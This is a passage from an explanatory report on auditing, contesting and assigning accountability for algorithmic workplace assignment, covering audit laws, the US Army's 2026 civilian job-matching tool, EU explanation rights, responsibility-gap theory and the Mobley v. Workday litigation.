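The audits are also narrow. *Pramana* describes the required test as a comparison of selection rates by protected group, the same kind of calculation as 0.30 / 0.40. In terms of the three objects of audit, the law requires auditors to examine only one pattern in the tool's output. They may look at other features of the tool, but they don't have to check whether the scores predict good work, whether reviewers catch errors, or what happens to candidates after the software ranks them. The law allows a tool to be used if it has been audited and people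 are told about the audit, even if the result is poor.

For assignment, the larger gap is that the law covers hiring and promotion but not an employer's use of software to decide who works nights, who joins which project or who moves to another city. The City Council has begun to look at the employees affected by such decisions. *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, but the study places no duty on employers.

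Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The ban avoids arguments about what counts as a proper audit, but someone still has to detect the discrimination. Without audits, that may fall to workers who each know only their own result.

### Who audits, with what access, and who acts

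An auditor who did not build the system may still depend on the people who did. If the personnel director chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor risks losing work by writing a harsh report. A vendor that pays for one audit and shows it to every customer has the same influence. An employer can reduce the problem by having its board or a joint committee with the union choose the auditor, fixing the fee in advance, and agreeing before the work starts that workers will see the findings. An internal audit office can be independent enough if it reports to someone other than the personnel director. A military service could use its inspector general.

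In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their firm's work collecting audits under the New York law and building a tool that automates them. They found problems with what data the audits require, how reliable that data is, which groups the audits include and which ratios they use. These criticisms are plausible and come from practical experience, but a firm that sells more thorough audits has an interest in criticizing existing ones.

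The access an auditor needs depends on what is being audited. Auditing the pattern of assignments requires only a list of assignments and the group each person belongs to. Auditing the model requires running test cases, and preferably seeing the training data and weights. Auditing the process requires talking to managers and watching them work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the New York rules largely let the auditor decide what access and evidence to use. Two audits with the same title may therefore rest on very different work. Readers should check whether an audit states what the auditor asked for and did not get.

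Vendors can make access difficult. *Pramana* points out that when a system's workings are hidden, an auditor has to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs afterward. It proposes storing evidence for each candidate as the system runs. The vendor may also have built its product on another company's model and be unable to let anyone inspect that model. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) examines this problem in hiring software. An employer has the most influence before it signs the contract, so that is the time to require test access and notice of any change to the underlying model.

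Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, but employers may have this information for only some staff, or for none. If people who fear discrimination are less willing to state their ethnicity, the comparison will be least reliable where it is needed most. In a small unit, even a table of totals can identify somebody. An outside auditor can hold the group data separately, publish figures only for larger groups, and privately warn the unit's head about any problems found in the files.

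An audit finding changes nothing unless someone has the power and the duty to act on it. That person should not be the auditor, because an auditor who redesigns the system will be checking their own work the following year. Each finding needs a named manager, a deadline and a decision about what happens to the system in the meantime. The employer should decide some responses in advance. For instance, it could agree to suspend a scoring model if a gap between groups is too large to attribute to chance, and to have someone read the files if a gap appears in a unit too small for statistical analysis.

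The response should also match the fault. Retraining the model won't help if a clerk entered certificates late, and changing vendors won't help if managers turn down women whom the software recommends. Someone then has to correct the wrong assignments already made, starting with those of people such as B who can still be moved. The follow-up audit should test new cases as well as the old ones, because a vendor that knows the old cases can adjust its software to pass them.

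## Why assignments are hard to contest

Contestability is the assigned person's practical ability to challenge an assignment and have it changed if the challenge is sound. An audit may take months to find that a wrong certificate entry kept technician B from a post, but B knows whether the certificate is valid and could have pointed out the error on the day the plan appeared.

Employers often provide explanations, overrides or complaint channels that look like ways to contest an assignment but do less. An explanation lets B see that the file lists no certificate, but it doesn't change the posting. An override changes the posting, but only the manager can use it. A complaint channel lets B object, but the posting won't change if the clerk who reads the message can neither correct the file nor rerun the software. B can contest the assignment only if the objection reaches, in time, someone who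 can change the plan and must do so if B is right.

### What gets in the way

A rejected job applicant is usually told, but an employee whom the software passes over for a project may hear nothing, since she still has her job and nobody asked whether she wanted the project. Similarly, a nurse who has worked six of the last eight weekends has to find out for herself that she has grounds to object, probably by asking colleagues about their rosters.

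Each person's assignment also depends on other people's scores. In the plan worth 22, where every certificate is in order, technician C gets no post despite scoring 6 in P2. C would get that post if C's score there rose to 8, or if A's fell from 8 to 6. C may have evidence about C's own score, but the evidence about A's is in A's file, which C has no right to read. C is also unlikely to know that a two-point change in either score would have been enough.

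An employer can partly avoid this problem by telling C what would have changed the result, without giving anyone else's score. Someone from another department, or a union representative bound to confidentiality, could also read the colleagues' files and report whether the comparison holds. In a team of four, though, C will probably still guess whose file mattered.

Posts also fill quickly. By the time anyone reads B's complaint, A may know the equipment at P1 and C may have turned down other work. A correction becomes more disruptive every week, so a slow procedure favours whoever already has the post. Almutairi describes a similar problem in a system that forms teams of taxi drivers. Leaders who choose early have an advantage because the drivers they pick are no longer available to later leaders.

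The last obstacle is that B has to keep working there after complaining. An outside applicant who complains has little left to lose with that employer. B will see the same operations manager next week, and she may write the appraisal on which B's next scores are based. If she resents the complaint, B may get a 5 instead of a 7, and nothing in the file will link the lower score to the complaint. Having someone else raise the objection would help, but employers don't always allow it. U.S. Army guidance for civilian intelligence staff provides a committee to hear appeals when the Army displaces people from their jobs, but an employee may not file an appeal for a colleague.

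### When B is right

If B overcomes these obstacles and a replay of the run confirms the error, correcting the file puts B in P1 and moves A to P2. C, who had P2, is then left without a post.

When B objects to an assignment that went to C, B is in effect claiming C's place. C made no mistake and may have been doing the job well for a month. But most complaint procedures include only the employer and the worker who complains, so C would usually be left out. An employer that grants B's objection without hearing from C may make a second error while correcting the first.

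C's file could be wrong too. Suppose it omits a course that should raise C's score in P2 from 6 to 8. With both files corrected, the best plan puts A in P1, C in P2 and D in P3, for a total of 9 + 8 + 6 = 23, which is the plan the employer started with. Nobody moves if the employer handles both complaints together, but if it handles B's in March and C's in April, it will give B a post and take it away again, remove C and bring C back, and move A twice.

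Employers should therefore publish a plan as provisional, give everyone in the round a few days to correct their own files, and rerun the software once with all the corrections. C could still lose the place, but would know from the start that the assignment was provisional.

### Remedies and who pays for them

Some errors will be discovered only after the plan has taken effect. The employer can then remedy the error for B in several ways, and who bears the burden depends on which one it chooses.

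| Remedy | What B gets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the correct file | P1 | C loses a post and A has to move |
| Give B P2 and leave A in P1 | A post that suits B less | C loses a post, and the total falls to 20 |
| Hold P1 open until the objection is settled | A real chance of P1 | The unit at P1, which is a person short |
| Priority in the next round | Nothing yet | B waits, and somebody else may lose a place later |
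| Compensation | Money | The employer |

Rerunning the assignment gives B what B was due under the employer's own rules. It is the natural remedy while the plan is provisional, but it is harsh on C if C has since moved house.

Holding a post open protects B's chance of getting it, but the employer must guess in advance which post someone will dispute. With P1 empty, the best plan is worth 14. A unit could perhaps leave P1 empty for a week, but not for as long as a typical grievance takes.

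Promising B priority in the next round may not help B. If the same three posts come up again and B's file is correct, B will win P1 anyway. Priority matters only in a round that B would otherwise lose. Suppose only P2 and P3 are open next time. The best plan puts A in P2 and D in P3, for a total of 14, while any plan that includes B totals at most 11. Giving B a post would displace either A or D, who would then lose a post because of a clerical error in an earlier round.

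The US Defense Department runs a large job-placement scheme called the Priority Placement Program. U.S. Army guidance describes it as an automated, mandatory program that matches well-qualified employees who face displacement with vacancies elsewhere in the department. It is open to people who have declined a transfer beyond commuting distance.

Compensation does not affect A or C, and the employer, which kept the wrong file, pays it. The amount can be hard to set. If P1 carries an allowance of $3,000 a year and the replay shows that B would certainly have had the post, B has lost $3,000 a year for the length of the posting. If a language model supplied the scores and B wins P1 in only 70% of the new runs, $2,100 a year would be fairer. Neither sum replaces experience that B may need for promotion. An employer that can settle complaints cheaply also has less reason to fix its files.

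A sensible policy might be to rerun the assignment if it is still provisional. Otherwise, the employer would leave C in place, compensate B, and offer B the next suitable vacancy. But if the error had put someone without a valid certificate into P1, that person would have to leave the post for safety reasons, however long they had held it.

### The Army's civilian rebalancing

In March 2026 the US Army began telling thousands of civilian employees that their jobs were surplus. According to DefenseScoop's *Army gives some civilian employees days to accept reassignments*, reorganisation had left the service with roughly 20,000 vacancies and thousands of people in jobs that its new structure did not authorise. Officials expected the Army Command Matching Program to affect 5,000 to 6,000 people. They said it would avoid layoffs and prepare for outside hiring.

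Over the previous three months, commands had used an AI tool to match surplus staff with vacancies. The tool is part of Army Vantage, a data system developed by the software company Palantir. An official said the tool showed commanders their options and compared each person's location with the vacancies to flag posts within commuting distance before anybody had to move out of state. The search covered each person's own command first and then the whole Army. Commanders and personnel staff had to approve every move.

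Employees could volunteer for a vacancy, leave with a payment or early retirement, or wait for an involuntary transfer. Those offered a post in their own command had two days to answer, and those offered one elsewhere had five. A command can have units in several states, and the official who called the second kind of offer "non-local" accepted that a move within a command might also cross a state line. An employee could therefore have had two days to decide whether to take a family to another state, though the move itself might take several months.

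The payment for leaving was up to $25,000 and required three years of continuous service. Anyone who took it and returned to a federal job within five years had to repay all of it. Early retirement was open to people aged 50 with 20 years of service, and to anyone with 25 years. Employees had to weigh these options within the same few days.

Employees could appeal an involuntary transfer. Those who lost the appeal, or who turned down everything the Army offered, would lose their federal jobs. DefenseScoop does not report who hears the appeals, on what grounds, or how long a decision takes.

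All the information about the tool comes from Army officials, most of them unnamed. A spokesman, Colonel Marty Meiners, said on the record that the programme would place "talented civilians" where the Army most needed them and save billions. DefenseScoop said it was unclear how moving several thousand people could save that much. It also obtained an email in which Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, promised his staff that he would exhaust local options before considering posts elsewhere. DefenseScoop quotes no employee whom the tool matched, so the claim that commanders really decided rests on the Army's word. The short deadlines are easier to believe, because the officials who described them had no obvious reason to exaggerate how short they were.

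The officials also did not say how many of the tool's matches were poor, or how many the commanders rejected. An older Army system for placing officers gives some reason to ask. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Army automates job matching* (2020) said it would run out of information and assign people "to jobs for which they did not qualify". The Army corrected those cases and planned to collect better data. That was different software for a different workforce, but civilian personnel files may well have gaps too.

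A match that looks wrong to an employee may also be deliberate. In *From the DACM*, a DVIDS article on the Army's acquisition workforce, the Army tells staff that they may find themselves in roles outside their previous speciality, with training to help. An employee who objects that she has never done the job may be told that the Army knew this when it assigned her.

### What an Army employee can argue

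US rules give a matched employee few grounds to object. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, describes the general rules in its *Summary of Reassignment*. An agency with a legitimate organisational reason may move an employee to a vacant post at the same grade or rate of pay, even in another city. The employee should be qualified, but the agency can modify or waive the qualifications. It may ask for employees' preferences or consider their length of service, but it does not have to.

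Avoiding layoffs also has a drawback for the employees involved. In a formal layoff, which the government calls a reduction in force, each employee has a retention standing based partly on factors such as veteran status. OPM explains that an agency can reassign employees without regard to that standing, even if it has abolished their old posts. The transfer may be far better than dismissal, but the employee has no official order of priority to check, as a West Point cadet does when looking for a priority reversal.

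An employee whom the agency removes for declining a post in a different geographic area may qualify for severance pay, hiring priority and other benefits, but one who declines a post in the same area gets none of them. DCPAS's *Displaced Employee Benefit and Entitlement Information* (2025), a staff guide from the Defense Department's civilian personnel service, describes these benefits. An employee with two days to answer would need to know whether the offered post is in the same area.

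One older case shows how such a dispute can go. Leonard Szymborski, a civilian contract manager with the Army in Italy, had agreed that when his tour ended he would accept the first valid offer of a post in the United States. In January 2015 the Priority Placement Program offered him a post as a Navy contract specialist in Bremerton, Washington. He declined it because he believed he was not qualified, and the Army moved to dismiss him. The official in charge asked for a technical review, and several personnel officials found Szymborski well qualified, explaining that a certificate he lacked was not required on entry.

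Szymborski retired just before the dismissal took effect and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' cases. He lost in *Leonard Anthony Szymborski v. Department of the Army* (2016). Under the test the Board applied, the agency must first show that it had legitimate management reasons for the move, that the employee had adequate notice, and that the employee refused. The employee must then produce evidence that the move had "no solid or substantial basis in personnel practice or principle". The agency keeps the ultimate burden of persuasion, but the employee's standard is still hard to meet. Szymborski suggested that the Army should have consulted an expert he named, and the Board answered that nothing required the Army to do so.

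The Board may well have been right about his qualifications, and its order sets no precedent. But he could take his objection to an outside body only after refusing the post and facing dismissal, and the final answer came 22 months after the offer. The test also covers whether the agency had a good enough reason to move him, but not whether a colleague would have been a better choice or whether there was a vacancy nearer home. An employee who could prove that the Army's matching tool had read the wrong location code might persuade a sympathetic commander, but would be much less certain to win an appeal.

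Later changes have mostly concerned other procedures. In August 2026 OPM (2026) announced that it would take over layoff appeals from the Board. Its list of cases does not include dismissals for declining a transfer, so the Board presumably still hears those appeals. According to Federal News Network's *Army speeds firing process for civilian employees* (2026), the Army issued a memo on 7 July that speeds up dismissals for poor performance. Employees now have seven calendar days to defend themselves, unless a union agreement provides otherwise, whereas earlier versions allowed at least seven. That deadline could matter to someone the Army has moved into an unfamiliar job.

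Federal News Network also wrote that the Army plans to cut more civilian jobs in 2027. It put the civilian workforce at about 188,000, while DefenseScoop put it at 250,000, so the matching programme affected either 3% or 2% of the workforce, depending on which figure is used. The Defense Department seems unlikely to learn much from all this. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found the department had no plan to review the effects of eliminating some 78,000 civilian positions in 2025.

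### Rights in European law

None of these US rules deals specifically with software. Several European rules do, although they are more useful for getting a worker an explanation than a different post.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that means. The case involved a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data in a form she can understand, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

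For B, that would be one sentence: "With a valid certificate on file, you would have had P1." The replay described earlier produces this information, and the sentence discloses nobody's score. The court also ruled that the firm can't simply withhold material that it regards as a trade secret or that contains other people's data. The firm has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. This partly solves the problem of colleagues' files, though few workers will go to court over a shift.

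The right covers automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 of the same law restricts. An employer may therefore owe B less of an explanation if its managers make the decision themselves than if they simply approve the system's output. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a manager makes the final decision. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

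Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A nurse whom the software keeps putting on nights could argue this fairly easily, while B, who missed a better posting, might find it harder. The system must also count as high-risk, and a worker who invokes the right before the main rules for such systems start in December 2027 may face a dispute over whether it applies yet. The article gives a right to an explanation, but not to a review or a new decision.

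The Platform Work Directive goes further. Workers on platforms such as Uber will be able to get an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to discuss it with a contact person with the competence and authority to do so. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation.

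These rules could make assignments contestable in practice, because they give the reviewer a deadline and the worker a remedy. For a single ride, the remedy will nearly always be money, since the passenger has already left with another driver. The directive does not say what happens to the other driver if a longer-lasting assignment has to change, which is the same problem as C's.

Member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a state does so, a driver there generally can't rely on it in a claim against a private company. Even after that, the directive will cover only platforms, so it won't require any of this from a hospital or telephone company that schedules its own employees with very similar software.

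### Whether workers think it is fair

Workers do not necessarily dislike taking assignments from software. The best evidence comes from warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers collect products from shelves using pick lists. In one of these warehouses, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day experiment, described in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. They randomly assigned workers to get their lists either from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm or from a person.

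The same rule determined the lists in both groups, but workers who got theirs from the machine rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and picked about 16% to 18% faster. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results. A likely explanation is that workers expect a person to save the easy lists for friends.

The experiment is good evidence of what workers prefer, but because the rule was the same, their ratings can't have reflected any difference in how it treated them. The machine also didn't make it easier to challenge a list. Pick lists are a small matter, and another soon follows, so someone who is happy to let a machine choose their next shelf may feel differently about letting one decide which city they work in.

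People seem to have more mixed feelings about team assignments. In *You Want Me to Work with Who?* (2017), Jahanbakhsh, Fu and colleagues studied university courses in which instructors formed project teams with a program called CATME. Students filled in a survey about themselves, the instructor decided which answers mattered, and the program assigned the teams. Students liked that the teams had a rational basis but had concerns about how the program formed them. Almutairi goes further and argues that purely algorithmic assignment can make members less committed to their team's goals, though he had not yet run his own experiment with real teams.

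Feeling fairly treated does not show that an assignment is contestable. B might be content with being left out of the plan, believing that a neutral program had compared everyone's scores, and so be less likely to ask about the certificate. Conversely, C may have had a full hearing before losing P2 and still feel badly treated.

Complaint figures can mislead. Suppose an employer assigns 20 people wrongly. Four of them complain, and the employer corrects three of those assignments. It can truthfully report that it upholds 75% of sound complaints, although 17 of the 20 mistakes remain. A better measure would start with errors an audit has found and count how many of the people affected knew about the error, how many raised it, how many got a remedy, and how long that took. The employer should also check what happened to these people's scores in the following year.

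### Appeals and the need for speed

Employers may object that appeals defeat the purpose of assigning people quickly. If a ward is two nurses short at six in the evening, nobody can wait for a hearing. When one worker appeals, colleagues whose assignments depend on the outcome also can't sign a lease or book a school place until the appeal is decided. A firm deadline for appeals therefore protects them as well as the employer.

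OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026), the proposal behind the August announcement, justified changing layoff appeals partly by predicting greater efficiency and lower costs for agencies. Under the final rules, OPM will normally decide from documents and hold a hearing only when they can't settle an important dispute. It aims to issue a first decision on a layoff within 120 days, and points out that the Board resolved only 55.8% of its cases that quickly in the 2025 financial year. Employees may reasonably worry that the government's personnel agency will now judge other agencies' layoffs, even though OPM says it will keep its adjudicators separate from officials involved in the case. The employing agency has 30 days to hand over its complete record and certify that nothing is missing, a requirement that would be useful for assignments everywhere.

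Even 120 days is too long for most postings, but many objections don't need a tribunal. B's objection concerns one fact, which a telephone call can settle, and a computer can rerun the plan in seconds. Moving people takes the most time, so the employer can avoid most of the delay by hearing factual objections before anyone moves. Objections to a judgement, such as whether a score of 6 should have been an 8, take longer. The employer could let the assignment go ahead and offer money or a later post if the objection succeeds. In the example of the ward at six in the evening, the nurse would work the shift and complain the next day, and the remedy would be extra pay or a free weekend.

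The Army's timetable shows that a short deadline may save little time. Commands spent three months on the matching, and a move could take several more, but some employees had two days to answer. Allowing two weeks instead of two days would add 12 days to a 90-day move, or about 13%. If one in ten of 5,500 people also raised a factual objection, and each objection took an hour of staff time to check, checking them all would take one person 550 hours, or about 14 weeks. This may be an underestimate, since some objections would reveal errors that affect other people. The work is still modest given that the penalty for refusing a wrong match is losing one's job.

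## Who answers for an assignment

An appeal may get technician B into the right post without anyone explaining why the wrong certificate entry stayed in the file. The clerk entered the renewal late because her office updates certificates once a quarter. Someone senior had approved that schedule, and the operations manager spent thirty seconds on each name before approving the plan, so each of the three can blame the others or the software.

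*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article by Bovens that is much used in the study of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an operations manager who tells a staff meeting that she takes full responsibility but then answers no questions has not been accountable to anyone.

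Causal responsibility is narrower. The replay showed that the clerk's late entry caused B's exclusion, but that alone doesn't mean she did anything wrong. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong, and she may deserve none if she kept to her office's schedule. Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, usually by ordering someone to pay, and an employer can be liable even if its managers behaved well. Being accountable may also help the clerk, since her explanation could clear her.

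### Actors and forums

The actors in an assignment include the manager who approved it, the HR office that runs the process, whoever set the rules and weights, whoever keeps the data, the vendor, and the author of any performance report that the software read. Bovens (2005) allows the forum to be as intangible as the general public or a believer's conscience, but B needs a more tangible one.

The manager's superior can question her the same afternoon and affect her career, but may be the person who gave her one hour for 120 names. A court can compel documents and award damages, but only if somebody sues. An inspector general, who investigates complaints inside an armed force or agency, can usually get records without a lawsuit but can generally only recommend changes. In German firms with more than 20 employees, the works council, a body elected by staff, must consent to most transfers. It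 can refuse on grounds including unjustified harm to the person moved or to colleagues, so it could speak for C as well as B.

B can ask questions and judge the answers but cannot impose consequences. B is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense only if one of these other bodies will act on B's complaint.

### An officer left off a list

A case where every entry in the file is true is harder than B's. Suppose a superior praises a major accurately, but in wording that rarely earned high scores from past boards. Software trained on those scores ranks the major just below the cut-off for a command course. A reviewer with one morning to check the list sees nothing wrong with the names on it and approves it. Much the same happened to the intelligence officers whom the US Army's AutoCSL missed, but people noticed in time.

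In *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023) imagine a similar situation, in which a promotion board receives computed metrics for each officer, such as the chance of succeeding in the next rank's key assignments. Officers must make sure that their files are accurate and complete before the board meets. This duty would not help the major, who could read every line of the file and find no mistake.

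Board members sometimes make allowances for circumstances that a rating doesn't show. In the Air Force, a senior rater can give only a limited number of "Definitely Promote" ratings, and Gelder and colleagues report that board members sometimes speculate about whether a rater wanted to give one but had none left. A model given only the rating can't account for that possibility unless someone designs it to.

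Gelder and colleagues argue that, legally, technology is a tool and the employer is responsible for fair employment practices. The employer therefore owes the major an explanation, but this doesn't establish who inside the organisation has to provide it. Gelder and colleagues call this a difficult question, because one organisation may collect the data, another curate it and a third reshape it before anybody trains a model. They suggest giving each party some stake in reducing the risks and perhaps defining what each must do to avoid liability. They consider the Defense Department's principle that its personnel remain "responsible" for AI too broad to act on.

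### Many hands

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. People deserve blame for an outcome only to the extent that they contributed to it and acted knowingly and freely. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little, and few know what the others have done. An outcome can therefore be clearly wrong even though nobody did enough, or knew enough, to deserve the blame for it.

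Thompson preferred to ask what each official had caused and chosen, and to judge each excuse on its merits. "I had only one morning" is a good excuse if the reviewer had told her superior that a morning was too short, and a weaker one if she hadn't. Thompson thought that two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. A general who never saw the list can resign over it without anyone learning what went wrong, and if everyone in a command of thousands is equally responsible, nobody in particular has to explain anything.

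One objection is that all the excuses may be good, leaving nobody to answer for the wrong. But somebody designed the process that made them good. When Thompson returned to the subject in 2014, he proposed making people responsible in advance for designing such processes well. This seems right for assignment software, because a design error will affect every list until somebody fixes it.

Sharing a task can also make people less careful. Suppose four people check a list, and each has an 80% chance of catching an error. If they work independently, all four miss an error 0.16% of the time. If each relies on the other three and checks so lightly that the chance falls to 30%, all four miss it 24% of the time, which is worse than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

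The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and described three further obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. The last is still common. Gelder and colleagues note that open-source licences usually provide code "as is", with no warranty, which can protect both the original programmers and the firms that build on their work.

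### The responsibility gap

Many hands were a problem long before computers. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, also a philosopher, argued that machines that learn create a new one:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns can fully foresee or control what it will do.
3. So there are things such a machine does for which nobody is responsible.

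In the major's case, the software learned to mark down that wording from thousands of old reports. Nobody programmed it to do so, and its developers may have been as surprised as the major.

Philosophers who deny the gap usually reject the demand for such detailed foresight. A dog owner can't predict when the dog will bite but is still responsible for letting it off the lead. Likewise, an army that chooses software it can't fully predict is responsible for that choice. Daniel Tigard, who argued in 2021 that there is no gap, adds that there are several ways to hold people responsible. One is to ask them to answer for a decision, which remains possible when a machine has learned something unexpected.

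A careful owner whose dog had never bitten anyone before may owe the postman money but deserve little blame. Matthias's defenders can fairly point out that an employer that tested its software thoroughly could be in the same position. The employer would still be accountable in Bovens's sense, because it can explain what it tested and why it went ahead, and a forum can decide that the tests were too weak.

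The gap also shrinks as people learn about a system's faults. Before the first list, the developers could not have known which phrases the model would score lower, although they could have known that models trained on text often pick up differences in style. Once one branch has lost its officers this way, anyone who lets it happen again without checking cannot claim to be surprised. In the example of the four technicians, there is no gap if people typed in the scores and rules, because the solver learned nothing.

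### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a position that operators of automated systems can end up in. An operator shares control of the system with designers, managers and software, and has only a small part of it. After a failure, people may still blame the operator, who was closest and acted last. The operator then takes the blame for the whole system and protects its reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

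Much of her evidence comes from aviation. In Gelder and colleagues' summary, airlines relied increasingly on autopilots, but the nearest human operators still got the blame for accidents, sometimes even when the automation had restricted what they could do. Gelder and colleagues expect the same pattern with personnel software, and think the people closest to its use may bear the most legal liability. In the major's case, that would be the reviewer who had one morning.

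Operators sometimes make serious mistakes, and an airline trains and pays its pilots to take over when the autopilot fails. If reviewers could never be blamed, they would have less reason to check anything. Elish's argument still allows operators to be blamed in proportion to their control, and the five conditions for holding a decision give a rough measure of that control. If a reviewer had the information, competence, time and power to change the list, and would have faced no penalty for doing so, her superior can fairly ask why she left it alone.

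A better objection is that assignments differ from air crashes. A crash leads to a public inquiry and pressure to name someone responsible, but neither follows when an officer misses a course unnoticed. The Army general who publicly explained AutoCSL's missing officers blamed the wording of reports and named no reviewer. For assignments, then, the more likely danger is that nobody takes the blame. The reviewer becomes a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the system's failure, mainly when a case reaches a court or a newspaper.

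### Rules that require a human

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2022 article, he surveyed 41 such policies. They rely on people to catch a system's mistakes, but the research he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't, so the rules offer little protection. They also make flawed software look acceptable because a person checks it, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person. Without the reviewer's signature, the service might have had to explain why it trusted a ranking based on the wording of reports.

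However, the experiments mostly tested people who lacked time, information or a reason to disagree. The Army branches and Danish recruiters described earlier had more information, and they improved on the software's lists. A rule that requires a reviewer may be worth having if it also makes the employer give reviewers time, information and a reason to disagree, and prove that they catch errors.

Green proposes something similar. Before agencies adopt a system, he wants them to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit their case to public review. An employer could get some of that evidence by planting errors, but would have to repeat the test because reviewers' attention may fade.

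Gelder and colleagues recommend independent review bodies for sensitive uses such as promotion boards, but warn that the people who commissioned a system may feel that formal approval absolves them. Approval by a single reviewer can have the same effect. Reviewers may also become too cautious if they are blamed for every harm but not for the benefits they block. A review body should therefore have to give reasons for refusals as well as approvals, and the commissioning office should remain answerable for results after approval.

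### Who could have known, and who could have acted

Whoever wrote the major's report should answer to a senior officer for whether it is true and specific. They should not answer for the software's score, because they knew what the major had done but probably not how the software would score the sentence. If writers had to answer for scores, they would soon write to raise them and give every major the highest praise.

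The developers could not have known about this major, but they could have compared scores across branches before anyone used the list. They should have to explain whether they did, what they found and whom they told. The official who chose past boards as the standard and set the cut-off could have asked to see the files just below the cut-off. That official should explain why those boards were worth copying, because neither the developers nor the reviewer had the authority to decide that.

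The reviewer could have known very little about the major, because the major's name was not in front of her. She answers for how she used her morning and for whether she told anyone it was too short. Her superior answers for giving her only a morning and for not arranging for her to see any files below the cut-off.

As another check, Gelder and colleagues suggest comparing a board's choices with a separate algorithm's projections and investigating large differences. But if the second algorithm learned from the same old reports, it would probably be wrong in the same way.

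The major had the most reason to object but was the least able to find out what happened. In the promotion system that Gelder and colleagues describe, officers whom a board passes over may appeal but can't see the report on the board's deliberations. Confidentiality may let board members speak more frankly, but the service could still tell the major that the software had ranked the file below the cut-off and that no person had read it.

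### Mobley v. Workday

The central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a California hiring case, is whether a vendor has to answer in court for its software. Workday sells human resources software that other companies use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023, saying its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

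Workday had not been hiring for those jobs, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covered the company. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

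This reasoning makes it harder for a vendor and its customers to blame each other. Workday says that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. A customer might say that software it did not design removed the candidate before anyone saw the name. If a court accepted both statements, the candidate would have nobody to sue. Under the agent theory, the vendor's liability depends on the function it performed, whatever the contract calls that function.

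In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim collectively, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025). Labor and Employment Law Insights reported that Workday told the court its system had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. One person may have sent dozens of those applications. People aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

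On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the newer claims continue. One of them is that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment as proxies for disability, Channel NewsAsia reported. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She also let people outside California bring claims under the state's law, because they alleged that Workday's operations there had produced the scores and rejections, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In July the court refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring certain age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

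None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. In late August 2026, CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reported that the parties were still disputing what evidence they must hand over. Commentators have tended to overstate each step. Bussing read much-discussed coverage of an order from March, then read the order itself, and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that not much had happened.

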